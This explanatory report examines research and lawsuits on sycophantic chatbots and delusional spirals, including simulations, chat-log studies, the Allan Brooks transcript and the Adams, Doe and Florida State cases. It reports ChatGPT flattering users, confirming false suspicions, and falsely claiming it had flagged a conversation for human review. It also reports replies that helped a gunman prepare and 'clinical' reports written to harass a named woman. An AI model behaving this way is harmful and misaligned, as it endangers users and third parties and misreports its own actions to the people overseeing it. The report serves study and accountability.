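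A later study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), compared a sycophantic chatbot with one designed to stay impartial. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic version did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This counts against the simplest version of Gates's theory, in which a chatbot's agreement directly makes a user think worse of a spouse, although an experiment with a single conversation cannot rule out an effect over months.

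In the same project, 1,364 people were assigned to one of four groups for three weeks. Three groups had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and the fourth had none. Those with the sycophantic version became slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend less time with other people. They felt increasingly well understood by the chatbot, even though it kept no memory between conversations, and were more inclined to follow its advice.

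There is good evidence that an agreeable chatbot can leave people surer of themselves than a critical one does, and weaker evidence that it affects their relationships over time. A finding about average users does not rule out a much stronger effect on a few people. But Gates would need evidence from his wife's own conversations to connect findings about withheld apologies to the alleged poisoning.

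### Three agreements and a 10 per cent suspicion

Agreement can also strengthen a false belief without any appeal to the user's vanity. It is enough for her to treat the chatbot's replies as independent evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the size of the effect:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance if it is false)

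Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that her husband is reading her messages. She also thinks the chatbot judges such questions correctly 80 per cent of the time. She therefore expects it to agree with her 80 per cent of the time if her suspicion is true and 20 per cent of the time if it is false, so each agreement multiplies the odds by four. After three agreements the odds are 64 to 9, a probability of about 88 per cent.

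If the chatbot always agrees, it is just as likely to agree when she is wrong as when she is right. Each reply then leaves the odds unchanged, and she should still be at 10 per cent. The table also includes two intermediate cases. In one, the chatbot agrees automatically half the time and otherwise judges as she expects. In the other, it judges honestly but repeats a single judgement based on the same story.

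| Agreements | Independent and 80% right | Automatic half the time | One judgement repeated | Always agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 31% | 14% | 31% | 10% |
| 2 | 64% | 20% | 31% | 10% |
| 3 | 88% | 27% | 31% | 10% |

A one-sided account is a problem even for a chatbot that does not flatter. If her story leaves out the innocent explanation, all three replies will lack it too. Asking again adds no information about her husband, but it may feel like getting a second and third opinion.

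### Simulating a delusional spiral

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a fuller model of this process. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which user and chatbot reinforce a false belief in each other's messages. The model reduces the belief to a single question with two possible answers, one of them true. The simulated user starts at 50 per cent, and each round of conversation has four steps:

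1. The user voices one of the two answers, choosing it as often as she believes it. If she is 70 per cent sure of something, she voices it 70 per cent of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two facts about the question. Each has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the true answer and a 40 per cent chance of pointing to the false one.
3. The chatbot reports a fact. An impartial reply reports one of the two at random, while a sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the view she has just voiced, even if it has to invent it.
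4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Chandra and colleagues varied the proportion of sycophantic replies, π (pi), from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each value. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99 per cent sure of the false answer. With these settings, each reported fact multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 1.5, so a spiral requires 12 more facts for the false answer than for the true one.

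Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. They were significantly more common when just a tenth of replies were sycophantic, and half of conversations ended in one when all replies were. A spiral can start when a few early facts happen to favour the false answer. The user then voices that answer more often, and the chatbot, without aiming to mislead, supplies more support for it. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's views, caused fewer spirals at every value of π above zero, so both the feedback and the falsehoods contributed to the damage.

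#### A chatbot that reports only true facts

Chandra and colleagues next prevented the chatbot from inventing anything. Spirals became less common but did not disappear, because the chatbot could still choose which of two facts to report. Under the model's settings, when the user voices the false answer, an impartial reply supports it 40 per cent of the time. A sycophantic but truthful reply can support it whenever at least one of the two facts does, which happens 64 per cent of the time.

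A chatbot can mislead a suspicious wife without saying anything false if, for example, it discusses her husband's changed password but not that he came home early to cook dinner. To find out whether ChatGPT's replies misled Cheryl Gates, a reader would therefore need to check them for false statements and also know what she had mentioned in her husband's favour and whether the replies ever returned to it.

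#### A user who knows about the sycophancy

The researchers also simulated a user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how often it was. This made spirals much rarer, but when 10 to 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic, they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates, the user noticed the pattern and stopped relying on the replies. Moderate sycophancy was harder to detect because some of the replies were informative.

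Combining the two remedies did not eliminate the problem either. For an informed user, the truthful sycophant caused more spirals than the one that invented facts, probably because selective truths leave fewer signs of bias. The word "ideal" in the paper's title means that the user reasons correctly from what she sees, but she cannot see the facts that the chatbot left out.

### Objections and tests with real people

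The simulation shows that sycophancy can produce a spiral under certain assumptions, but it does not measure how often this happens in life. Chandra and colleagues chose the settings arbitrarily, but report that the general pattern does not depend on those choices. They also model only belief, leaving out the isolation and heavy use that often accompany such cases. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), which proposes a different mathematical model, criticises their work for explaining the shift into delusion through informal argument and case studies.

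Two other assumptions matter for the Gates case. The simulated user learns about the world only from the chatbot, whereas a wife can also observe her husband and talk to friends, which should make a spiral less likely. The simulated user also expresses each view in proportion to how strongly she believes it. A woman with a 10 per cent suspicion would mention it in only one message out of ten and say in the rest that her husband was probably innocent. Real people tend to open a chat when they are worried, so they may mention a suspicion far more often than that, which could make a spiral more likely.

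Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reached a similar theoretical result and tested it on 557 people. They proved that if a chatbot draws its examples from what the user currently believes, individual users become more certain while the average belief across many users stays the same. In the experiment, participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. Many other rules fit that sequence, including "goes up by two", so a chatbot could keep offering examples that confirmed a wrong guess.

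When the chatbot gave random even numbers, 29.5 per cent of participants found the rule. Only 5.9 per cent did with ordinary GPT-5.1, which raised their confidence about as much as a version designed to confirm their guesses. The result supports the idea that selective examples can make people confident without making them right. But a number puzzle involves no fear or loyalty, and participants had only three rounds. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views than those who used the neutral one, although they could discuss a different subject each time.

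#### Warnings

Real people also seem to make less use of a warning than the simulated user does. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic version of GPT-4o about a real conflict. Some saw a permanent banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly reduced their trust in the chatbot but did not significantly change how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

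The result for how much participants felt they were in the right is less conclusive than the paper's title suggests. The researchers had decided in advance that a reduction of 0.15 standard deviations would be large enough to matter, and their data do not rule out a reduction of up to about 0.2. Even so, the experiment weakens any claim that an on-screen notice would have protected Cheryl Gates from a sycophantic chatbot. That makes the failure-to-warn grounds harder to argue, but it could support an argument that OpenAI needed to change the model itself.

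People in a troubled relationship may also be less put off by flattery. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants generally found replies less warm once validation became excessive. The exception was personal conflicts about a relationship, where the most extreme flattery made replies seem warmer again.

#### Feedback in real chat logs

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) looked for the feedback loop in more than 390,000 messages from the delusional conversations of 19 people. The messages were consistent with a loop in which the user and the chatbot amplified each other's false beliefs. Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, while its influence on them lasted longer. The strongest effect was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. The Bayesian model leaves this effect out, because its simulated chatbot responds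 only to the view the user has just voiced. It is impossible to tell from the logs what these people would have believed without a chatbot, and a statistical pattern across 19 users does not establish what happened in any one marriage.

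## Allan Brooks and other long conversations examined in full

Outsiders have seen only a few of ChatGPT's alleged replies to Cheryl Gates, but far more of its replies to Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from the outskirts of Toronto. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Brooks, then 47, that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. He attacked nobody, and his false belief had nothing to do with a marriage. But he shared his whole chat history, so others could trace how the belief began, what kept it going and what ended it.

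Hill and Freedman (2025) reconstructed the case from that history for the New York Times. DT Next also ran their article, under the title *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

### Three weeks and a million words

Brooks spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT over 21 days, more than 14 hours a day. In over 5,000 exchanges, he wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. The full text was roughly ten times what GPT-4o's context window could hold, so no single reply can have drawn on all of it. The exchanges also ran across several chats. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, suspected that ChatGPT's memory feature carried the belief from one chat to the next. Brooks could also have carried it himself by starting each new chat already half convinced.

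Brooks's conversation started on 6 May, after his eight-year-old son showed him a video about pi. He asked ChatGPT to explain the number, and the discussion moved on to physics. When he remarked that current methods seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Toner identified the remark as the turning point, after which the replies changed from fairly accurate to flattering. Eight hours after his first question, Brooks, who had not finished high school, asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT answered "not even remotely crazy" and listed famous people without formal degrees.

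OpenAI had withdrawn its faulty GPT-4o update about a week before that first question. Brooks's lawyers say GPT-4o wrote the replies. If so, the restored version could still be severely sycophantic two months before Cheryl Gates allegedly began asking about poison. One user's experience cannot show how often that happened.

ChatGPT soon went beyond agreeing with Brooks. It named the theory "chronoarithmics" and reported success against encryption even though its real computer programs had made little progress. It urged Brooks to warn security agencies, and when almost nobody answered, it said the silence showed how serious his findings were. When Brooks then wondered whether he had attracted unwelcome attention, ChatGPT replied that surveillance by at least one national security agency was "now probable". Gates would need a reply like this to prove amplification, because it told Brooks that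 a passing worry about being watched was probably true.

Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, about once in every hundred exchanges, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. On 19 May he wrote that his brother thought he was having some sort of mania. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint*, filed for Brooks in Los Angeles, ChatGPT conceded that his behaviour looked wild from outside but said his brother had doubts because he had not followed the whole process. A friend of 20 years did not correct Brooks either, and replied "You might be onto something!" to one of his screenshots.

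### A fresh chat with Gemini

Brooks finally described the discoveries to Google's chatbot Gemini, which he used for work. Gemini put the chance that they were real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He took this answer back to ChatGPT, which responded after a long argument that the story was false.

Gemini may not have been safer than ChatGPT. Hill and Freedman gave excerpts of the ChatGPT conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and asked each for the next reply. Both models responded much as ChatGPT had, regardless of where in the conversation they started. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and had not eaten that day, both affirmed his supposed breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. The earlier Gemini chat probably went better because Brooks presented the whole fantastic story at once, with no earlier replies endorsing it piece by piece.

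That fits the controlled experiments in which a delusional conversation history made GPT-4o's answers riskier. The test was informal, though, and the article gives no scores or number of trials. Excerpts of fewer than 20 messages were enough to get the other models to go along with the delusion. If the same holds for conversations about a marriage, the content of the earlier messages may matter more than their number.

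People who examined Brooks's case disagree about his mental state. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and considered his cannabis use significant. Brooks disagreed about the cannabis, and the therapist he began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. There is reason to be at least as cautious about the word "delusions" in the Gates complaint.

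### What ChatGPT claimed about itself

After the belief collapsed, Brooks asked ChatGPT to report to OpenAI what had happened. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When he asked for proof, it claimed to have submitted several critical flags and marked the conversation for human review, but it had not escalated, flagged or marked anything.

Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, partly on safety research, read the transcript and published an analysis in October 2025. He found ChatGPT's claims that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained this ability since he left. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that the company confirmed it had not. Wilkins adds in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs*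 that ChatGPT has no access to the system that flags problematic chats to the company.

If a similar promise appears in the Gates logs, it would therefore be no evidence that anyone at OpenAI received a warning.

ChatGPT's admission to Brooks is no more reliable. His complaint quotes a reply in which ChatGPT said it had reinforced a false narrative, under a heading that presents this as an acknowledgement by both the product and OpenAI. But ChatGPT wrote the reply after Brooks had accused it, and may have been agreeing with his new view as it had agreed with his old one. An email from OpenAI's support staff is better evidence. After several formulaic responses, an agent wrote that the case revealed "a critical failure in the safeguards", though the agent was not reporting the result of a technical investigation.

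The suit seeks damages and a court order requiring better safeguards from OpenAI and Sam Altman. Some of its claims need checking, including the claim that "OpenAI's own research" found that sycophantic chatbots make people less willing to repair a conflict. That description matches the experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which were not OpenAI's. The difference matters for negligence because a company's own study would be much stronger evidence of what it knew.

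### Adler's automatic labels

Adler also ran the transcript through some of OpenAI's classifiers, which are programs that check whether a reply from ChatGPT showed a particular behaviour. The Tech Justice Law Project complaint reproduces his results for one chat.

| Behaviour | Share of ChatGPT's messages flagged |
|---|---|
| Affirming the user's uniqueness | 90.9% |
| Unwavering agreement | 85.9% |
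| Over-validation | 83.2% |
| Constant positivity | 81.8% |

The chat contained just over 200 messages from ChatGPT, about 4 per cent of its replies to Brooks in those weeks. Adler noted that the rate varied by conversation, so these percentages do not apply to the whole transcript.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of classifiers that OpenAI built with the MIT Media Lab. Adler's four labels probably come from the same family. Each classifier gives a language model a message, some of the preceding conversation and a question, such as whether the chatbot used a pet name. The model answers yes, no or unsure. The researchers treat the results as descriptive statistics, not as a precise account of any one exchange.

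They also warn of false alarms in long chats when a single flagged message marks the whole conversation. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per message, a 200-message chat would have an 87 per cent chance of at least one false flag. Adler avoided this problem by counting messages, but his figures have other weaknesses. He gives no comparison with ordinary use, and if the same labels flagged 60 per cent of GPT-4o's replies about recipes, 83 per cent would be much less striking. A label for agreement also can't show whether the user was wrong.

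Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the excessive validation, but that their output was disconnected from the rest of its safety system. His analysis is good evidence that detection was possible, but it does not establish that OpenAI ran these classifiers on Brooks's chats at the time and ignored the result. If Gates's lawyers argue that OpenAI monitored its users carelessly, they would need the same kind of evidence about the chats in his case.

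### Nineteen people's chat logs

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Their logs contain 391,562 messages, almost a third of them from one person's chats. GPT-4o accounted for 81 per cent of the messages whose model the researchers could identify.

The longest chat had 5,067 messages, but the median chat had 14. Of the 19 people, 14 supplied at least 50 separate chats. A delusional spiral can evidently span many conversations, most of them short, so Gates would not need to produce one very long chat for his account to be plausible.

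The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 53 possible labels, which they reduced to 28. One label covers chatbot messages that dismiss evidence against the user's view, and another covers users who say they feel alone. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, then read each message with the three before it and scored how well it fit each label from 0 to 10. A label usually applied at a score of 7, but labels about harm required a 9.

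To check Gemini's labels, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves, with three people judging each one. Gemini matched the majority 78 per cent of the time. It missed only 8 of the 191 cases that the majority recognised, but the majority disagreed with 116 of the 299 labels it applied.

#### How much was sycophancy?

The paper's main chart shows markers of sycophancy in more than 70 per cent of chatbot messages, although the introduction gives more than 80 per cent. The chart averages across participants, while the higher figure may give more weight to the heaviest users. Moore and colleagues use 70 per cent in their summary of the published version.

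Either figure covers more than flattery. The most innocent of the six sycophancy labels, for restating what the user has said, applied to 36.3 per cent of chatbot messages. Counsellors do this too, and it misleads nobody unless it supports something false. The label for ascribing grand significance to the user or the chat applied to 37.5 per cent, and is closer to what happened to Brooks. When human readers checked 53 sycophancy labels that Gemini had applied, the majority upheld only 29, so the true share is probably lower than 70 per cent, though still large.

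The beliefs in these logs also differed from those in the Gates complaint. Nine people developed pseudoscientific theories, nine discussed whether AI was sentient, and three felt somebody was watching them. The researchers' list of themes does not include suspicion of a spouse.

#### Replies to violent thoughts

Gemini found 133 messages in which users seemed to express violent thoughts about other people. Two researchers read them all and kept 82. They did the same for suicidal thoughts and kept 69 of 81 messages. The table gives the share of cases followed by each kind of chatbot response, and one case can count in several columns.

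| User expressed | Acknowledged the feelings | Discouraged harm | Encouraged or facilitated harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal or self-harming thoughts | 66.2% | 56.4% | 9.9% |
| Violent thoughts about others | 59.6% | 16.7% | 33.3% |

The 33.3 per cent figure is uncertain. Another passage in the paper gives 17 per cent for encouragement of violence, perhaps confusing it with the 16.7 per cent for discouragement. Humans had also verified the users' messages but not all of the chatbot's replies. In a check of ten messages labelled as facilitating violence, a majority of reviewers upheld only three of the labels. At that rate the real share would be nearer 10 per cent, but ten messages are too few to correct the figure reliably.

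The difference in discouragement is harder to dismiss. The majority upheld seven of ten labels for discouraging self-harm and three of ten for discouraging violence. Applying those rates would still leave discouragement at about 39 per cent for self-harm and 5 per cent for violence. The chatbots in these logs, mostly running GPT-4o, seem to have had weaker safeguards against users harming others than against users harming themselves, which helps Gates.

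But a user's message counted as violent only if it contained an explicit threat, plan or desire to hurt someone. A woman who asks about a poisonous plant, giving fear of her husband as her reason, has expressed none of these. The figures would therefore apply only to messages, if any, in which Cheryl Gates made clear that she intended harm.

Nolan recounts a case in which ChatGPT's safety filters responded too late. On 25 April 2025 Alex Taylor, who had come to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside its software, told ChatGPT that he planned to "spill blood". Its first replies appeared to encourage his anger, and it urged him to seek help only later. Police shot him dead that day after he reportedly charged at them with a knife. OpenAI finished releasing its faulty GPT-4o update that day too, so that version may have produced some of the replies.

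### What made conversations longer?

Moore and colleagues also estimated that chats continued more than twice as long, on average, after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. They continued more than 50 per cent longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient.

Affectionate replies may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed in a conversation may prompt such replies, and a lonely evening could lead to both the affection and the length of the chat. Safeguards that weaken as a chat grows would also put more affectionate replies into long chats.

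A pattern like this can arise even if the replies have no effect. Suppose a student has ten homework chats of 20 messages each and one late-night chat of 400 messages about feeling lonely. A tenth of the messages in the lonely chat are affectionate, and none of the homework messages are. An affectionate message then has about 200 messages after it on average, while any other message has about 132. Affection seems to make the rest of the conversation about 50 per cent longer, although in this example only the subject affected the length. Adjusting for how far through its chat each message came, as the researchers did, would not remove the difference, because it comes from comparing chats of different lengths.

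If ChatGPT agreed with Cheryl Gates more as she spent more hours talking to it, her growing distrust could also have caused both. Reading old logs can't establish whether the agreement increased her distrust or resulted from it. An experiment can separate these explanations by randomly varying the chatbot's replies.

### Who ends up in the sample

The researchers advertised for volunteers who felt harmed and also received logs through the Human Line Project, a support group. They excluded logs that showed no apparent evidence of delusions. The 19 people were therefore not a random sample of chatbot users, and the study cannot estimate how often chatbots cause delusions.

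Studying only users who reported harm also weakens the evidence linking sycophancy to that harm. If 70 per cent of GPT-4o's replies to everyone carried these markers, a study of harmed users would find 70 per cent too, and the figure would not explain why these users came to harm when millions of others did not. A useful comparison group would be heavy users who discussed similar subjects and remained well. The sample also leaves out people who still believe what the chatbot told them, since they have no reason to report harm.

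The published studies are also less independent than their number suggests. *The Dynamics of Delusion* appears to use the same 19 logs, and some of the 18 participants in *DelusionEval* probably supplied those logs too. Brooks helped connect the researchers with participants.

A random sample of chats would not solve the problem because, as Moore and colleagues argue in the *DelusionEval* paper, general collections miss the long histories and emotional dynamics of vulnerable users. AI companies hold the missing comparison data, and the researchers who studied the 19 logs want them to share anonymised records with outside scientists, covering both cases of harm and borderline cases in which a worrying pattern led to no reported harm.

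### What the full Gates logs could show

A similar reading of Cheryl Gates's chats would have to start with the complete export, which can contain more than appears on the screen. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a branching tree, so if a user edits an earlier message or asks for a new version of a reply, the old text remains on its own branch. Moore and colleagues followed one branch of each chat, but a court would need every branch. The full set could show that ChatGPT first refused a question about poison and answered when she tried again, or that she kept asking for new replies until ChatGPT agreed with her. The export can also include hidden instructions and context that influenced the replies.

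Readers could then find out who first raised each suspicion about James Gates. In Brooks's case, ChatGPT supplied the name of the theory, the supposed success against encryption and the claim that surveillance was probable.

Cheryl Gates's own doubts would be just as informative. Brooks's repeated requests for a reality check are the most damaging part of his transcript, because each one gave ChatGPT an easy chance to correct him. Readers could look for moments when Gates asked whether she was being unfair, mentioned something kind her husband had done, or reported that a friend disagreed with her. Automatic labels could help find these passages, but people would have to judge the passages themselves, ideally without knowing which side had hired them.

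Some questions would remain open even then. The mathematician Terence Tao examined Brooks's formulas and found nothing persuasive in them, but no expert can test a claim about a husband from the chat alone. The logs also omit what Cheryl Gates saw at home and heard from other people. Even if they prove that ChatGPT endorsed a suspicion just before she acted on it, she might have acted anyway. Brooks could explain afterwards what had persuaded him, but Cheryl Gates has given no public account of what she believed or why.

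## Other lawsuits over violence against third persons, and OpenAI's defence

Brooks used ChatGPT himself and says it harmed him. James Gates, by contrast, blames conversations he took no part in. Other people have sued from the same position, though the faults they allege vary widely. Suzanne Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT helped turn her son against her before he killed her. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that it deepened her former boyfriend's fixation on her. A survivor of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University and a victim's widow allege that it helped the gunman prepare.

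### Adams: months of agreement, no known talk of killing

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself in early August 2025 at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Microsoft that December. It was the first wrongful death suit to tie an AI chatbot to a homicide, as Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (2025).

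Soelberg posted several hours of video of his chats on YouTube, so outsiders can read far more of them than of Cheryl Gates's. ChatGPT told him that he was not mentally ill and affirmed his beliefs that people were conspiring against him, that his mother was monitoring him, and that she and a friend had tried to drug him through his car's vents. Cheryl Gates allegedly voiced similar fears about her husband, but press reports of her chats quote no reply that confirms them as plainly.

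Soelberg's conversations with ChatGPT went on for months. In the public ones, he does not discuss killing his mother or himself, and the reported allegations do not include any instructions for violence. If the unseen chats are similar, ChatGPT had no dangerous request to refuse, and its fault lay almost entirely in how it answered false beliefs. That makes Adams the closest fit to the sycophancy account. However, Soelberg posted only a selection of the chats on video, and he may have preferred to post replies that agreed with him. The estate says OpenAI has declined to provide the full history.

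The estate describes general warnings. It alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing of GPT-4o into a week, over its safety team's objections, and instructed the model not to challenge false premises. Collins and colleagues do not report that anyone complained about Soelberg's account or that OpenAI's systems flagged it. The estate also accepts that he was already mentally unstable when he began using GPT-4o, so it has to show that the chatbot made him more dangerous to his mother.

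### Doe: written reports and a restored account

Doe sued in San Francisco on 9 April 2026. Her *Complaint* (Edelson PC, 2026) concerns a 53-year-old entrepreneur who, after months of heavy ChatGPT use, became convinced that he had invented a cure for sleep apnoea. GPT-4o allegedly called his work a "remarkable breakthrough" and treated helicopters near his home as evidence of surveillance. When Doe urged him in July 2025 to see a mental health professional, he replied that ChatGPT had rated him "a level 10 in sanity".

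In the same email he wrote that ChatGPT used to tell him he was "metabolically broken" and had changed its view after "thousands of hours" of his input. If so, the chatbot at first disagreed with him and later agreed, which could happen if its safeguards weakened over long use. But he is an unreliable witness to his own conversations, and the change could also have come from a new version of the model, since OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times during its first year.

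After Doe ended the relationship, GPT-4o allegedly wrote dozens of reports about her in the style of clinical assessments. One gave the man an integrity score of 96 per cent and Doe 26 per cent. Another described her attempts to get him help as "weaponized concern". He sent such reports to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. Part of her injury is easier to trace to ChatGPT than any injury in the Gates case, because the text it wrote humiliated her, even if he would have believed the same things without it. Tracing his later death threats to ChatGPT also requires showing that its text influenced his decision to make them.

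Doe has not had direct access to the chats, including the man's prompts, so her lawyers relied on the reports, his emails and changes in his behaviour. If he told ChatGPT to write a hostile assessment with a low score, the result owes as much to ChatGPT following instructions as to sycophancy. In either case, refusing to write psychological profiles of a named private person would have prevented the reports.

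#### What OpenAI knew about the user

On 28 August 2025 OpenAI deactivated the man's account for activity it categorised as "Mass Casualty Weapons", and rejected his appeal the same day. On 29 August it restored the account and apologised. He then sent the company's safety team a link to one of the reports, which gave Doe's full name. On 13 November Doe wrote to OpenAI, identified him as her stalker and asked for a permanent ban. A support agent called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she heard nothing more. Police arrested the man in January 2026 after weeks of threats. He faced charges over bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon, but a court found him incompetent to stand trial.

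Doe's lawyers allege that a human reviewer restored the account although it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion", but that conversation may not have existed yet. They know of the title from a screenshot the man sent on about 25 September, almost four weeks after the restoration, and elsewhere they cite it as evidence that he grew more dangerous afterwards.

The flag also concerned weapons, not stalking. Much of the man's writing was about breathing and suffocation, so a reviewer could have concluded that an automated system had mistaken it for a weapons project. That explanation would not excuse OpenAI's response in November, when an identified victim described the harassment and named the user. OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it was first informed of the situation, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked,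 Judge Says*. This is hard to reconcile with the November exchange, unless "the situation" meant the man's release from custody, which a court ordered the same day.

Doe's first claim is negligent entrustment, which means supplying something dangerous to a person who is likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to a drunk driver. She could win on that claim even if GPT-4o had never flattered anyone. Her case alleges both sycophancy and a failure of account review, and the evidence for the account review failure is stronger because it includes OpenAI's own emails.

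### Florida State University: answers to questions

The shooting on 17 April 2025 killed two people and wounded six. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued OpenAI in May 2026, as Martin (2026) reported in *The widow of a man killed in a Florida mass shooting*. Madison Askins, who was injured in the shooting, sued in federal court in July. Florida has also sued the company, and the state's attorney general has announced a criminal investigation.

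*Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed for Askins, names Phoenix Ikner as the gunman and describes his months of extensive ChatGPT use. Ikner allegedly told ChatGPT that he was lonely and depressed and had been bullied, and its replies were friendly and flattering. It also advised him to seek therapy and twice gave him a suicide hotline. He later discussed extremist politics and earlier school shootings. ChatGPT allegedly identified his guns from photographs, explained how to use them, told him when the student union was busiest and discussed how many victims would attract national attention.

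Askins's lawyers call this "sycophantic assistance", but the long replies they quote read like encyclopaedia entries. ChatGPT does not praise Ikner or approve of an attack in any of them. It ends some by offering more detail, which may keep a conversation going but is not agreement. The warmth the lawyers describe concerned Ikner's personal life, and a chatbot with no tendency to flatter could have given the same answers about guns and crowds.

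They mainly describe failures of refusal and detection. A new gun owner might ask how a safety catch works, a student might ask when the union is busy, and a journalist might ask what makes a shooting national news. These dual-use questions become alarming when a lonely young man who keeps returning to the subject of school shootings asks all three, and a filter that checks messages one at a time would miss the connection.

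Nobody is said to have reported Ikner to OpenAI, so the alleged warnings consist of his own messages. Two pieces of supporting evidence also date from after the shooting. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update a week later, so that version cannot have written the replies. In August 2025, the company said that it sent dangerous conversations to human reviewers, but this does not establish what system it had in April.

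### Which fault mattered in each case

The table sets out what three different improvements might have changed if the allegations are accurate.

| Case | Less agreement with the user | Stricter refusals | Better account review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Probably the largest effect | Little to refuse in the public chats | Useful if reviewers could recognise delusions about a relative |
| Doe | Fewer reports that took his side | No profiles of a named private person | Access could have ended in August or November 2025 |
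| Florida State University | Probably little effect | Some answers about weapons and crowds withheld | Months of messages read together |
| Gates | Suspicions perhaps less fixed | Information about poison withheld | Depends on what OpenAI could see, and when |

Gates's account begins with suspicion of a family member, as in Adams, and ends with requests for information, as in the Florida case. If the allegations in those two cases are right, a faulty response by ChatGPT to either the suspicion or the requests can contribute to violence on its own.

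### Public information, foreseeability and the duty to warn

Responding to the Florida allegations, an OpenAI spokesperson quoted by Martin said that ChatGPT gave factual replies with information available "broadly across public sources" and did not encourage illegal or harmful activity. This implies that the attack might have happened anyway if Ikner could have found the same facts with a search engine and, separately, that ChatGPT did not strengthen his wish to attack if it only supplied facts.

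ChatGPT, unlike a web page, could draw on Ikner's earlier messages, and Askins's lawyers stress that its memory feature is on by default. This argument depends on the relevant messages having been in the context window or in memory when Ikner asked, which can be established only from the records. The public-information defence is weaker in the other two cases, because Soelberg could not have looked up whether his mother was spying on him, and Jane Doe's integrity score of 26 per cent does not appear in any reference work.

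OpenAI has also asked a federal court in Florida to throw out a woman's suit over the FSU shooting. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The two sides tend to mean different things by foreseeability. Plaintiffs argue that OpenAI could foresee that some users would turn violent after a chatbot endorsed their delusions or answered their questions. OpenAI argues that it could not foresee what one particular user would do. The plaintiffs' broader sense may be enough for a design defect claim, but a duty to warn a victim usually requires something closer to OpenAI's narrower sense. Doe has evidence of foreseeability in the narrower sense because she told OpenAI who was threatening her. The published allegations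 in Adams and the Florida cases contain no comparable notice.

The number of ChatGPT users gives OpenAI a practical argument against reporting every flagged user to the police. The company claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If a detector wrongly flagged only one user in 100,000 each week, it would produce 7,000 false alarms, and reporting them all would expose many innocent people to investigation. The plaintiffs can reply that they also propose milder measures, such as ending a conversation or restricting an account.

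American law generally does not require anyone to protect a person from someone else's violence unless they have a special relationship with the victim or the attacker. In the best-known exception, *Tarasoff* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. A chatbot company can object that it is not a therapist and that its staff never read most conversations. Doe could reply that staff did read about her.

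In the Gates case, it is unclear whom OpenAI would have had a duty to warn. James Gates's wife allegedly presented herself as the likely victim. A reviewer who believed her might have concluded that she was in danger, and would have had reason to warn him only if her messages revealed a different purpose.

### Product, service or speech

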